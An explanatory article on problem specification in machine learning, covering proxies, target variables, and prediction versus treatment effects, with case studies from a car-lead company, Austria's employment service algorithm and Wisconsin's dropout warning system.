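# Problem specification in machine learning: how the framing of a question determines what an AI system's output can mean

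## What specifying a problem for machine learning involves

Problem specification in machine learning is the set of choices that turns a practical goal into a task for a model. Someone has to choose which decision the model will serve, which people or cases it will cover, what outcome it will predict and over what period, and how people will use the result. Tax authorities make these choices when they use a model to pick returns for audit, as do hospitals when they use one to find patients for extra care. Researchers more often call this problem formulation. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of the analyses that language models write, describes it as the passage from a practical goal to a question that data can answer.

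A model can predict an outcome accurately and still be useless for the decision at hand because of what its output represents.

### From past cases to a score

Most predictive systems in government and business use supervised learning. The developer starts with a file of past cases. Each case has features, written X, which are facts available at the time of the decision, such as a loan applicant's income, debts and years in work. It also has a label, written Y, which is the outcome as someone later recorded it, such as 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. A training procedure searches a large family of functions for one whose outputs f(X) come as close as possible to the labels. The developer then applies that function to the features of new applicants, whose outcomes are not yet known. The output is called the score.

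"Close" needs a definition, and a common one is the average squared error, (Y − f(X))². Among cases that share the same features x, the expected squared error splits in two:

E[(Y − f(x))² | X = x] = Var(Y | X = x) + (E[Y | X = x] − f(x))²

The variance is the spread of outcomes among cases with the same features, and no choice of f can reduce it. The squared gap is zero when f(x) equals E[Y | X = x], the expected value of Y given the features x. Training therefore pushes the model towards the average outcome for cases with those features. When the label is yes or no, that average is a proportion, and the score is an estimated probability. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, write the probability being estimated as P[Y = 1 | V = v], where V stands for everything known about a person at decision time.

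Suppose a lender's files include 200 past borrowers whose income, debts and work history were very similar to a new applicant's, and 170 of them repaid. A good model will give the applicant a score of about 0.85. Real files rarely contain so many close matches, so training also draws on less similar cases, which is one reason the score is only an estimate. The score means that similar borrowers in the files tended to repay. The lender can't tell from it whether a smaller loan would improve the odds of repayment, or whether making the loan is a good idea.

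Even that modest meaning depends on choices. Cases are "like this one" only in the features that somebody chose to include, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that one person can score above another with one set of features and below them with a different set. The recorded cases come from this lender's files, which have no repayment records for people it turned away, and Y is whatever was entered in those files under that name.

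### The chain from goal to action

Mitchell and colleagues work through an example from American criminal justice, in which a judge must decide whether an arrested person will wait for trial at home or in jail, and may consult a risk score. The score comes near the end of a series of steps that begins with a policy goal.

| Link | Definition | Pretrial example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | The change in the world that someone wants | Fewer people in jail before trial, with no loss of public safety |
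| Decision | The choice among the available actions in each case | Release, set bail or detain |
| Construct | The thing the decision-maker cares about but cannot record directly | Whether this person would commit a crime while free |
| Target variable | The recorded quantity that the model predicts | Re-arrest before trial |
| Score | The number the model gives for a new case | An estimated probability of re-arrest |
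| Action | What someone does at a given score | Detain at or above a threshold, release below it |

Each step in specifying a problem can leave something out. Mitchell and colleagues observe that much of the research literature reduces the judge's decision to two options, release or detain, although a court could also send text-message reminders of hearing dates or help with transport and childcare. A model built for that two-way choice leaves out the other options.

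Going from a construct to a target variable usually requires a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the construct. One widely used American algorithm used health spending as a proxy for health need. Re-arrest is a proxy for crime, but it depends on what the police do as well as on what the defendant does, so a group that the police arrest more readily after an offence will look more criminal in the data than it is. Testing the model will not expose this because, as *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) explains, developers usually test a model on cases whose labels come from the same process as the training labels. The test therefore measures the model's accuracy in predicting the labels, not its validity, which is whether it captures what its makers meant it to capture.

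Finally, a threshold turns the score into an action, such as detaining a person whose score is at least c. The intended use is the stated role of the output in the decision. American drug regulators call this the context of use, and EU law calls it the intended purpose. A score that a judge weighs among other considerations has a different intended use from the same score applied by an automatic rule. The use also determines the estimand, which is the exact quantity that an analysis should estimate. The analyst ought to state it before choosing a method. For example, a court deciding whom to release needs the probability that a person would be re-arrested if released. If it is deciding whom to send reminders, it needs a treatment effect, which is the difference a reminder would make.

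People with technical training can struggle to specify a problem. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) reports an exercise with 37 students in a graduate course, all of whom had taken at least one machine learning class. After a 45-minute lecture with worked examples, the students formed teams, chose a field and had half an hour to describe a predictive task in it and the harms it might cause. The finance team proposed to assess "creditworthiness", which is a construct, and named no recorded quantity for it. In the organ transplant team, some members described the task as deciding who *should* receive an organ, and others as predicting who *would* receive one at a given hospital. A hospital's records contain labels for who received an organ, but not for who should have. One half-hour classroom exercise is weak evidence about professionals,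 though Black and colleagues say it matches their experience with practitioners in public policy.

### How "lead quality" became a credit score

A company's own data scientists have colleagues who know the business and months to get the problem specification right. Passi and Barocas describe how this went at one company, where one of them worked as a data scientist from June to November 2017. Their account draws on more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of field notes. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a later study of how data scientists construct target variables, calls it the most detailed account of problem formulation in practice.

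DataVector is a pseudonym for a large American e-commerce and media company. Its subsidiary, CarCorp, sold car dealers "leads", which were the names, addresses and employment details of people who wanted a car loan but had low credit scores (between about 300 and 600) or little credit history. CarCorp's project manager, Brian, wanted to use data science to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

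Lead quality was a construct, and colleagues disagreed about what it meant. Some judged it by the lead's salary, others by whether the dealer had the right car in stock. Everybody on the business side agreed only that a good lead brings the dealer business, and they narrowed this to whether the person could finance a car. But dealers approve loans by different rules, so a person whom one dealer would finance might be worthless to another. The teams therefore settled on a definition that varied by dealer. The task became to match each lead with the dealer most likely to finance them, which made the dealers' decisions the target variable.

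That version was close to what CarCorp wanted, but it failed for lack of labels. CarCorp handled nearly two million leads in 2017, but few dealers told the company which ones they had approved, and they had little incentive to. The data scientists advised the business team to invest in collecting dealers' decisions. Meanwhile, both teams looked for something already in the files that could substitute for those decisions.

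Credit scores were an obvious candidate because dealers give them great weight. Ron, a business analyst, described two people with the same age, income and housing payment. A dealer could finance only one of them because their credit scores were far apart. Adding credit information improved CarCorp's predictions of financeability where the company had it, but it had this information for only about a tenth of its leads, and never as exact scores. US law bars a company from obtaining a person's exact score from a credit bureau without that person's consent, and people had no reason to give consent to a firm that does not lend. CarCorp instead had approximate ranges, some from applicants and some from third-party lending agencies. The new idea was to use machine learning to predict the range for the remaining nine-tenths of leads.

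The ranges overlapped. One supplier might use 476–525 where another used 451–500, so the ranges could not serve as labels. While a data scientist, Alex, was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts proposed a single cutoff at 500. Market analysis, supported by word of mouth in the trade, indicated that a score above 500 greatly raised a person's chance of approval. The cutoff made most of the overlaps irrelevant and turned the task into a yes-or-no classification of whether a lead's credit score was above 500.

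Each of these steps had a sensible reason. Together they produced what Passi and Barocas call a "chain of proxies", in which the credit score stood in for a dealer's decision, the decision for financeability, and financeability for quality. At best, the final model's output would have meant the share of past leads with similar features whose reported credit range was above 500. Because that output didn't depend on the dealer, the model would have given every dealer the same answer about a lead, even though differences between dealers had prompted the matching task.

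The model did not even get that far. Too many leads fell in the 476–525 range, which straddles the cutoff, and Alex's best attempts to separate them did little better than chance. Adding free tax data by postal area made no difference. The team considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but decided against it because they could not tell whether the data would help without paying for it first. The project stopped two months later.

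Alex blamed the data, while Ron blamed the problem itself, meaning its latest version. Ron said CarCorp's leads were not a random sample, because people came to the company when they had trouble getting credit. Good credit has more or less one explanation, he said, but bad credit has thousands, such as gambling, divorce or an unstable income some years back, and CarCorp could not capture them. This is quite a plausible account of why a model struggles to tell a score of 490 from one of 510. But the project had set out to improve lead quality, and Ron was now explaining its failure by the difficulty of sorting people on either side of 500. The project had not tested whether dealers' decisions were predictable, because CarCorp lacked the records to do so.

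The change of target also mattered to the people looking for a loan. Under the matching task, nearly every lead had some chance of reaching a dealer, but the model would have followed the dealers' past preferences, including their prejudices. The cutoff at 500 could have kept everyone below it from reaching any dealer, even if dealers had financed such people before, but it might also have brought dealers some customers they would once have passed over. Passi and Barocas do not think it is obvious which is fairer. They report that the team never explicitly debated the ethics of either.

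One project cannot show how common such drift is. Passi and Barocas chose this one because the work of formulation was especially visible in it, though they saw similar dynamics in several others. *Measurement as Bricolage* uses the term "swapping" for this move, in which data scientists change the outcome variable when a lack of data makes the original infeasible. *From Business Problems to AI Solutions* (2026) examines formal methods for translating business problems into AI tasks and finds that practitioners still choose the type of task by expertise, without systematic guidance. It gives reducing customer churn, which was roughly CarCorp's aim, as an example of a goal that allows several formulations.

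### Older warnings from statistics

Statisticians knew the difficulty from consulting. Statistics courses teach two kinds of error in hypothesis testing, finding an effect that does not exist and missing one that does. Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, added a third, "giving the right answer to the wrong problem", and attributed it to poor communication between the statistician and the researcher.

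In Kimball's first example, an engineer who studied corrosion wanted the mean and variance of some particle sizes. The engineer brought a busy statistician a list of 19 diameters, from 25.6 down to 0.7, and explained that the method could not detect anything smaller. The statistician assumed the list was a sample with its lower end cut off and gave the engineer a paper on truncated normal distributions. But the engineer had let the particles settle in a liquid and measured what percentage remained above each size. The times of the readings determined the diameters, so the actual data were the percentages. The mistake was discovered only because one of the engineer's calculations fell far outside the range of a printed table. If the number had fallen inside it, the engineer would have left with a mean and variance that were worthless even though they were computed correctly.

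Five years later, John Tukey's *The Future of Data Analysis* (1962) urged analysts to prefer an approximate answer to the right question, "which is often vague", over an exact answer to a wrong one, "which can always be made precise". CarCorp's move from dealers' decisions to a cut at 500 fits this warning well. Tukey's next sentence adds that an analyst's knowledge of what the problem really is will itself be approximate at best. On that view, nobody can settle the specification at the outset, and some revision along the way is good practice. CarCorp went wrong by revising its specification to suit the available data without checking the revisions against the goal.

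Hand (1994), in *Deconstructing Statistical Questions*, argued that much statistical work was misdirected in this way, and that translating a client's question into a statistical one is among the hardest parts of an analysis. In one of the paper's examples, an English and a French researcher compare the fuel efficiency of two types of car, with two cars of each type. The English researcher measures miles per gallon, gets 1 and 4 for the first type and 2 and 2 for the second, and prefers the first type because it has the higher average, 2.5 against 2.0. The French researcher measures gallons per mile. The same cars now give 1 and 0.25 for the first type and 0.5 and 0.5 for the second, so the French researcher prefers the second type because it has the lower average, 0.5 against 0.625. Both calculations are correct. "Efficiency" is a construct with no agreed measure, and the researchers' proxies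 for it, though both reasonable, rank the two types in opposite orders when averaged. Hand's solution is to ask what the buyer will do with the car. Most people have a journey to make and want to know how much fuel it will take, which favours gallons per mile.

The choice of error measure can cause the same problem. A model that minimises squared error estimates a mean, and one that minimises absolute error estimates a median, but Hand complained that analysts often adopt these measures by default. In a recent Significance magazine article, Hand recalls the 1994 American baseball strike, in which players and owners disagreed about average pay. The median describes what a typical player earns, and the mean, multiplied by the number of players, gives the wage bill. Hand also repeats a remark attributed to the statistician George Box, that analysts make a "big approximation" when they replace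 the problem they want to solve with one they can solve, and a "small approximation" when they solve it. Reports of a model's accuracy concern the small approximation, so they do not show how well the solved problem matches the intended one.

*CRISP-DM 1.0* (Chapman, Clinton and colleagues, 2000) sets out a standard process for data mining, written for an industry consortium that included DaimlerChrysler and the software firm SPSS. Its first phase, "business understanding", requires the analyst to find out what the client really wants, to avoid "producing the right answers to the wrong questions". The guide then separates the business goal from the data mining goal. If the business goal is to increase catalogue sales to existing customers, the data mining goal might be to predict how many widgets a customer will buy, given past purchases, demographic details and the price. A company could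 meet this data mining goal perfectly and still not know which customers would buy more because of a catalogue. The guide offers little advice on how to get from the business goal to the data mining goal, a step that Passi and Barocas call "underspecified in the extreme".

Once a team has chosen the cases, the features and the target variable, the model's score can only mean an estimate of that target for cases of that kind. A better algorithm will not turn a credit range into a dealer's decision. Whether the estimate is relevant depends on its intended use. Average miles per gallon, for example, is a good guide for a driver with a fixed amount of fuel but a poor one for a driver with a fixed distance to cover. How much either of these points matters in a given system is an empirical question. A proxy may follow its construct so closely that the difference matters little, and a score that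 a team built for one purpose sometimes serves another well enough, but an accuracy figure cannot establish whether it does.

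## Deciding whether the decision needs a prediction

Deciding whether to release a defendant requires a probability, such as the chance that they will miss court. Deciding whether to send a reminder requires an estimate of how much it would change that chance (the treatment effect), which an ordinary risk score does not provide. Many public programmes still use risk scores to decide whom to help. Whether this is a mistake depends on the programme's purpose and how much its effect varies from person to person.

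### The umbrella and the rain dance

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, illustrated the distinction with two toy decisions. One policymaker faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance. Another sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work. A study of rain would help with both decisions. But the rain dance is worth paying for only if it causes rain, whereas the umbrella decision needs only the chance of rain, because umbrellas don't affect the weather. They argued that economists had concentrated on problems like the rain dance and neglected problems like the umbrella, which machine learning is well suited to solving.

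The mathematics is short. Let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome and π(X₀, Y) the payoff. Changing the action can change the payoff directly, and it can also change the outcome, which changes the payoff in turn. The chain rule adds the two:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀)

The direct term, ∂π/∂X₀, requires a prediction because its size depends on Y, which nobody knows yet. The other term requires a causal estimate because it contains ∂Y/∂X₀, the effect of the action on the outcome. This causal term is zero for an umbrella, which does not affect rain, while the direct term is zero for a rain dance, which has no value apart from the rain it might bring.

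Suppose staying dry is worth 10 and avoiding the nuisance of carrying an umbrella is worth 2. If the chance of rain is p, the expected gain from taking the umbrella is 10p − 2, which is positive whenever p is above 0.2, so a forecast of p is enough to decide. Now suppose farmers are deciding whether to hold a rain dance, and rain is worth 100 to them. The expected gain from the dance is 100 times the difference between the chance of rain with it and the chance without it. A forecast of 5% or 90% doesn't measure that difference.

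Most public decisions are choices between acting and not acting, so differences suit them better than derivatives. Write Y(1) for the outcome if the agency acts and Y(0) for the outcome if it does not. The gain from acting is then

π(1, Y(1)) − π(0, Y(0)) = [π(1, Y(0)) − π(0, Y(0))] + [π(1, Y(1)) − π(1, Y(0))]

The first bracket fixes the outcome at what would have happened without the action, and the second contains whatever the action changes. A training course for unemployed people is meant to change whether they find work, so nearly all of its value is in the second bracket. That value is hard to estimate because the records never contain both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same person.

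### Operations that come too late

Kleinberg and colleagues' real example was hip and knee replacement. About 500,000 people a year have one of these operations through Medicare, the American public insurance programme that mainly serves older people. Each operation costs roughly $15,000, and recovery is painful and can take months. Someone who dies soon afterwards has gone through that pain for little benefit. The value of the operation therefore depends on how long the patient will live, and after the first weeks the operation does little to change that. The researchers predicted death between 1 and 12 months after surgery, leaving out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them.

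Their sample contained 98,090 patients who had a joint replaced in 2010, of whom 4.2% died in that period. They trained a model on two-thirds of the patients, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on the rest. Among the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk, 24.2% died. (For the riskiest hundredth, the paper gives 56% in its text and 43.5% in its table.) They then simulated giving the riskiest tenth's operations to eligible lower-risk patients who had not received one. Across Medicare, this would avert 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

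Even this exercise makes a causal assumption, that the operation is equally useful to everyone who survives the year. Kleinberg and colleagues offered some support for it. They found that physical therapy, joint injections and doctor visits for joint pain, which should indicate who stands to benefit, did not vary significantly with predicted mortality. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, replied that patients recover at different speeds, may suffer severe complications without dying, and may prefer to take the risk. They also pointed out that for each futile operation averted, nearly four people who would have lived would have to wait. They conceded that their objection is weaker if only the riskiest 1% of operations are reallocated. Predicted mortality is clearly relevant to this decision, but three-quarters of the riskiest tenth of patients survived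 the year, so it is a better reason to talk with the patient than to refuse the operation automatically.

### Ranking by need and ranking by benefit

Suppose an employment service has one place left on a training course and two jobseekers who want it.

| Jobseeker | Chance of work without the course | Chance of work with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% | 22% | 2 points |
| Ben | 50% | 65% | 15 points |

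Anna needs help more, but Ben would benefit more from it. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) formalize the two rules in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. Targeting on baseline risk ranks people by E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without help for people with features X. Targeting on effect ranks them by E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], the average treatment effect for those people. Even a model that estimates Anna's 20% and Ben's 50% perfectly may contain no information about the last column of the table.

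If the service wants as many people as possible in work, it should choose Ben. Giving 100 places to people like Ben would produce 15 extra jobs, while giving them to people like Anna would produce 2. If the service believes its first duty is to the people with the worst prospects, it has a reason to choose Anna, but it would have to value a job for her at more than 7.5 times a job for Ben. Such a service should probably look for other help that would do more for her.

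American courts face this choice. Scores for the risk of missing a court date inform decisions about detention, and some courts also use them to assign supervised release, which can mean electronic monitoring in one county and counselling in another. Liu and colleagues quote guidance that release conditions should be the least restrictive that "reasonably assure court appearance and community safety", which depends on what happens once the conditions are in place. Other guidance would send limited resources to the people "least likely to succeed". The two can conflict, because the people at highest risk may need more support than they get, and closer surveillance may catch more of them breaking minor rules.

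Organisations often rank by risk because effects are harder to estimate. To estimate an effect, the analyst needs records of similar people who did and did not receive the help, and must know that nothing unrecorded, such as a caseworker's impression of someone's manner, influenced both who received it and how they fared. A randomised trial meets that second condition by design. Most deployed models estimate E[Y | X] from records that mix people who received help with people who did not, so their scores may match neither column of chances in the table.

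Good estimates of effects do not guarantee better decisions either. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier large pilot in which researchers randomised caseworkers' access to a tool that recommended the employment programme with the best estimated effect for each jobseeker, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

### The Austrian employment service

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to spend its money on the job seekers who would benefit most, but to identify them with models that predicted who would get a job. It announced the system in October 2018 and began testing it the next month. In *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020) reconstructed how the system worked from technical papers, official reports and the service's answers to inquiries.

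A contractor, Synthesis, used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability. The short-term target was at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within 7 months, and the long-term target was at least 180 days within 24 months. The features were gender, age group, citizenship, education, health impairment, care obligations (for women only), production or service work, the local labour market and employment history. Synthesis built a separate model for each target, for each of four populations, such as young adults and people with gaps in their records, and for each of 12 points in a spell of unemployment, which made 96 models in total.

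| Group | Rule | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| A | Short-term chance of work of 66% or more | Less, because they would probably find work anyway |
| B | Everyone else | Most of the spending on training and other programmes |
| C | Long-term chance of work of 25% or less | Fewer such programmes, and supervision by an outside organisation |

The AMS justified this by its experience that expensive programmes did not significantly raise the chances of people in groups A and C. The scheme depended on this claim about treatment effects. The claim has some support for group A, because a person with a 90% chance of work can gain at most 10 percentage points. Group C has no such tight limit. Someone with a 20% chance might resemble Anna, or might reach 45% with the right course, and the models gave both the same score.

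The first technical paper reported only the models' precision, the share of people placed in a group who turned out to belong there. It was 80–84% for group A and 81–91% for group C. A precision of 85% in group C means that 85 of every 100 people placed there did not find lasting work. The figure would be just as high if training could have helped half of them but nobody had offered it. Austria's Ombudsman Board pointed out that if predictions of low prospects were accurate, the service's support had not improved those prospects.

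Public criticism focused on discrimination. A model that Synthesis published as an illustration deducted 0.14 from a woman's total before converting it to a probability. The AMS replied that the models reflected the "harsh reality" of the labour market. Allhutter and colleagues answered that such a score presents employers' behaviour as a personal characteristic of the jobseeker. They also warned of a loop in which people in group C receive less support and do worse as a result, which then lowers the scores of similar people.

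The deduction's effect on a particular woman depended on how her score was used. It could move her from group A to group B, where she would get more help, or from B to C, where she would get less. Allhutter and colleagues note that Australia, Ireland and Sweden use profiling to give people at high risk of long-term unemployment extra help early on. In such a system, the same deduction would make a woman more likely to get that help.

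The AMS's main defence was that its advisers would make the final decision and that the score was only a "second opinion". It also said it had set the cutoffs so that errors would tend to fall in group B, where support was greatest, and that people under 25 would keep full support whatever their group. Allhutter and colleagues doubted that advisers with heavy workloads would often overrule the system. In Poland, caseworkers using a similar system hardly ever changed its classifications.

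Austria's data protection authority stopped the project in August 2020, a few months before its planned national launch, objecting that the project lacked a legal basis and amounted to prohibited automated profiling. The Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS that December, but a higher court ordered it to reconsider the case. The administrative court ruled for the AMS again in September 2025 because advisers could override the system, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The data protection authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal.

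The victory had little practical effect. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had already deleted the system and its data, losing work worth about 2.5 million euros, and that its head, Johannes Kopf, said it would not revive the project. The ruling depended on who made the decision and did not settle whether people in group C would have benefited from the training they stood to lose.

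### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin, by contrast, used its scores to prioritise the students with the worst prospects. In 2012, the state's education department launched the Dropout Early Warning System, partly to narrow large graduation gaps between groups. In 2019–20, over 94% of White students finished high school on time, compared with 75% of Black students. The system used more than 40 features to estimate each middle school student's probability of graduating on time. Schools received a list with a colour beside each name: green for low risk, yellow for moderate and red for high, as Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023) describes. The department advised schools to attend to high-risk students first, and the support they offered, such as tutoring or counselling, varied by school.

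Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined predictions of on-time graduation for about 215,000 eighth-graders (aged 13 or 14) in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. Nearly 97% of the students rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those rated moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those rated high-risk. The scores had an AUC of 0.80, meaning that a randomly chosen on-time graduate had a higher predicted chance of graduating on time than a randomly chosen student who didn't 80% of the time.

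The scores understated students' chances of graduating but ranked students in roughly the right order overall. The ranking was less reliable between White and non-White students. Among students whose actual graduation rate was 80%, White students had scores of around 0.35 and non-White students closer to 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the White students first, although the two groups were equally at risk.

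The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cutoff, to test whether the labels helped anyone. A student was labeled high risk if the score plus a margin of error, usually about 0.03, fell below 0.785. Students with scores of 0.754 and 0.756 are practically alike, but the first was labeled high risk and the second moderate risk. If students just below the cutoff graduate more often than those just above it, the label is the likely reason.

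The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). The moderate label, compared with the low one, raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). The labels may have had no effect or a large one. A true effect of 5 points would be worth having, since it is about the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The design also provides little evidence about students far below the cutoff, who were the system's main focus. After nearly a decade of predictions, the state could show that it had identified which students were likely to drop out, but not that the predictions had helped them.

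Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the available data and another only on facts about students' schools and districts, such as school size and local income. They compared the 11% of students whom each model ranked as most at risk. On the full model's list, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% on the school-and-district model's list. If, as the researchers assumed, an intervention raises the chance of graduating by the same amount for any student who is not already almost certain to graduate, targeting either list would produce the same increase in graduations.

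"Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools" concludes that Wisconsin could target schools just as effectively as individual students, and with less data. Targeting schools would also give the state more ways to help, because it can improve a school's facilities or reduce its class sizes but can't do so for one student. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of its dropouts. In an interview with The Markup (2023), Juan Perdomo, the paper's lead author, called the school-level approach "much more actionable".

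The conclusion depends on the assumption of equal effects. If the aim is to reach future dropouts, the full model does better. Of every 100 students on its list, 39 failed to graduate on time, compared with 32 on the school-level model's list. The researchers acknowledge that school-level targeting also misses struggling students in successful districts. They attribute the strength of the school-level model to Wisconsin's heavy segregation and warn against applying the result to places like New York City. Still, the study found no evidence that the extra accuracy of individual scores led to more graduations.

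### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues turned worries like these into a general argument. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future outcome and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. Ranking college applicants by predicted grades is one example. The definition excludes ranking high schools and admitting students from the best ones, so it would also exclude Wisconsin's school-level alternative.

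Wang and colleagues make seven objections. Good predictions may not lead to good decisions, the target variable rarely matches the construct, and the training data rarely match the population on which the system is used. Social outcomes are hard to predict, errors fall unevenly on different groups, people cannot effectively contest their scores, and people change their behaviour to improve their scores. The first objection challenges the central argument of *Prediction Policy Problems*. Wang and colleagues give the example of two students with the same high risk of dropping out, one of whom is failing courses while the other is about to move to a different city. Tutoring might keep the first in school but would be wasted on the second. They report that in none of the cases they analysed could an agency identify the best intervention without causal modelling.

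Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and selected eight consequential systems from them, including tools for pretrial risk, child maltreatment, hiring and school dropout. They found concrete or partial evidence for every objection in every system. Since developers justify these tools by their accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and the tools fall short on all three, they call the whole category "presumptively illegitimate". They mean that the developer or agency should have to justify a system before using it, instead of leaving critics to prove harm afterwards.

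The argument for shifting the burden of proof is persuasive where the stakes are high and people have no alternative provider, as with courts and employment offices. It doesn't show that predictive systems are worse than what they replace. Much of the evidence is partial or circumstantial, often because companies disclose little. Several of the objections also apply to caseworkers and simple rules, as Wang and colleagues partly accept. Human judgement can be inconsistent and biased, and Wang and colleagues note that organised interest groups can lobby for a place in priority categories.

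They still see advantages in categories that people can understand and debate, such as the age groups and occupations that determined who could get COVID-19 vaccines first in the United States. For some scarce goods, they suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

### When a prediction is enough

The objection about interventions matters much less if help has about the same effect on everyone. If a course raises every jobseeker's chance of work by 5 points, 100 places will produce 5 extra jobs whoever gets them. The service can then give the places to the people with the worst prospects without reducing the total. Perdomo and colleagues made a similar assumption about Wisconsin, and found no sign of markedly different effects in the subgroups they could test. But their confidence interval for students overall was 14 points wide, so they could have missed sizeable differences.

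A prediction may also be enough when the aim is to find the worst-off. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, studied programmes of this type, in which an agency wants to find the people with the lowest outcomes so that it can assess and support them. Let β be the share of the population the agency wants to reach and α the share it can afford to screen. The value of a model f is the fraction of the target group that the screening finds:

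V(α, f; β) = Pr[f(x) ≤ t(α) | Y ≤ t(β)]

Here t(β) is the outcome below which a person counts as worst-off, and t(α) is the score below which the agency screens someone. The formula contains no treatment effect. For this aim, the causal question arises only when the agency chooses what to do for the people it finds.

But screening more people may help the agency find them more than better predictions would. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compare the two with the prediction-access ratio, which divides the gain in V from extra screening by the gain from a more accurate model. They measure accuracy by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains.

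Suppose an agency wants to reach the worst-off fifth of a population, can screen a fifth of the population, and has a model with an R² of 0.25. If outcomes and errors follow normal distributions, the agency will find about 44% of the target group. Raising R² to 0.45, which would be a remarkable improvement for a social outcome, would increase this to about 54%. Doubling the number of people screened instead would increase it to about 69%. That gain is roughly 2.4 times as large, so the agency should expand screening unless doing so costs more than 2.4 times as much as the better model.

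The researchers proved that a small expansion of screening helps at least as much as a small improvement in prediction whenever R² is between 0.15 and 0.85 and the agency can screen no more people than it wants to reach. They say that most current systems have an R² of about 0.2, which is within that range. Improving prediction helps more when the agency has almost no predictive information, or when the model is already nearly perfect and capacity equals the size of the target group. The researchers found the same pattern in records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers, even though the data do not meet the model's assumptions. Larger expansions of screening did even better in those data.

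These results support using prediction but weaken the case for elaborate models. They also depend on two conditions that an agency has to check. Screening must not harm people who turn out not to need help, but it may if a high-risk label carries a stigma. Useful help must also exist for the people it identifies. An agency that reliably finds the worst-off people, like Anna, but raises their chances by only 2 points hasn't done much for them.

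*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) offers a more optimistic reply. It calculates the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. In each case the marginal value of public funds, meaning the public benefit per dollar of net government cost, was infinite, because the algorithm produced benefits and paid for itself. The paper concludes that governments should spend much more on developing and carefully evaluating such tools, not that they should necessarily expand these particular uses. This is good evidence that prediction can be useful for policy, but an agency cannot infer from it whether its own system will work.

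### Treating a deployment as an intervention

Liu and colleagues, who include Perdomo and all four critics of predictive optimization, propose to judge each system by what happens when an organisation starts using it. They add the decision to the usual setup of features and an outcome, so the developer has to set out how a score will change what staff do and how that will change people's lives. Introducing a model is then a policy change like any other, and its effect is the difference between outcomes with and without the model.

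That comparison needs a realistic alternative. Without a model, an agency usually relies on caseworkers' judgement or on priority categories, such as those many American cities use for housing vouchers, rather than choosing at random. The model has to improve on these and justify its cost against other uses of the same money, such as more staff. Making this comparison can lead to a different specification, or to no model at all. The AMS would have had to find out whether training helped people with low scores, perhaps by offering places at random to some of group C, before building a system that assumed it did not.

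*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* similarly argues that developers of medical prediction models should focus on changes in treatment and patient outcomes instead of predictive performance, because even an accurate model can do harm once doctors act on it. For example, if doctors withhold a treatment from patients with poor predicted survival, those patients may die for lack of it, which would make the predictions appear correct.

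Evaluations of this kind can also show that a system works. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. Unlike Wisconsin's labels, the programme paired data with a specific form of help, and the trial measured their combined effect.

Measuring the effect of decisions takes time and money. Wang and colleagues point out that a lender testing the effect of its decisions may have to wait years to see who repays, and that the results may hold only where the lender collected them. A vendor can sell one risk score to a hundred agencies, but each agency offers different help to different people, so an effect measured in one may not hold in another.

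## Choosing the outcome the model is trained to predict

Once an agency has decided it needs a prediction, it must choose a recorded quantity for the model to predict. Hospitals record bills and diagnoses, and colleges record grades and test scores, but neither directly records constructs such as a patient's need or a student's work ethic. Someone must decide which recorded quantity will stand in for the construct. The model will then learn to predict that quantity, including any ways it differs from the construct.

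### From a construct to a column of data

Social scientists have long treated this as a problem of measurement. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought their methods to machine learning. They start from the measurement model, a set of assumptions that links a construct to recorded data. Suppose a researcher uses income as a proxy for socioeconomic status, which is a person's social and economic position relative to others. Let s be the person's status, i their true income and î the income on record. The simplest measurement model makes two assumptions:

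s = i and î = i

The equation s = i reduces status to income, which is wrong for an artist with great wealth and low earnings. The equation î = i assumes that the records contain no errors. That assumption failed in Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. Its software added up the wages a claimant received during a one-month window that began when they applied. Someone paid £1,000 a month might receive one payment on 30 March and the next on 29 April. If both fell in the same window, the software would treat the person as earning £2,000 a month and reduce their benefit.

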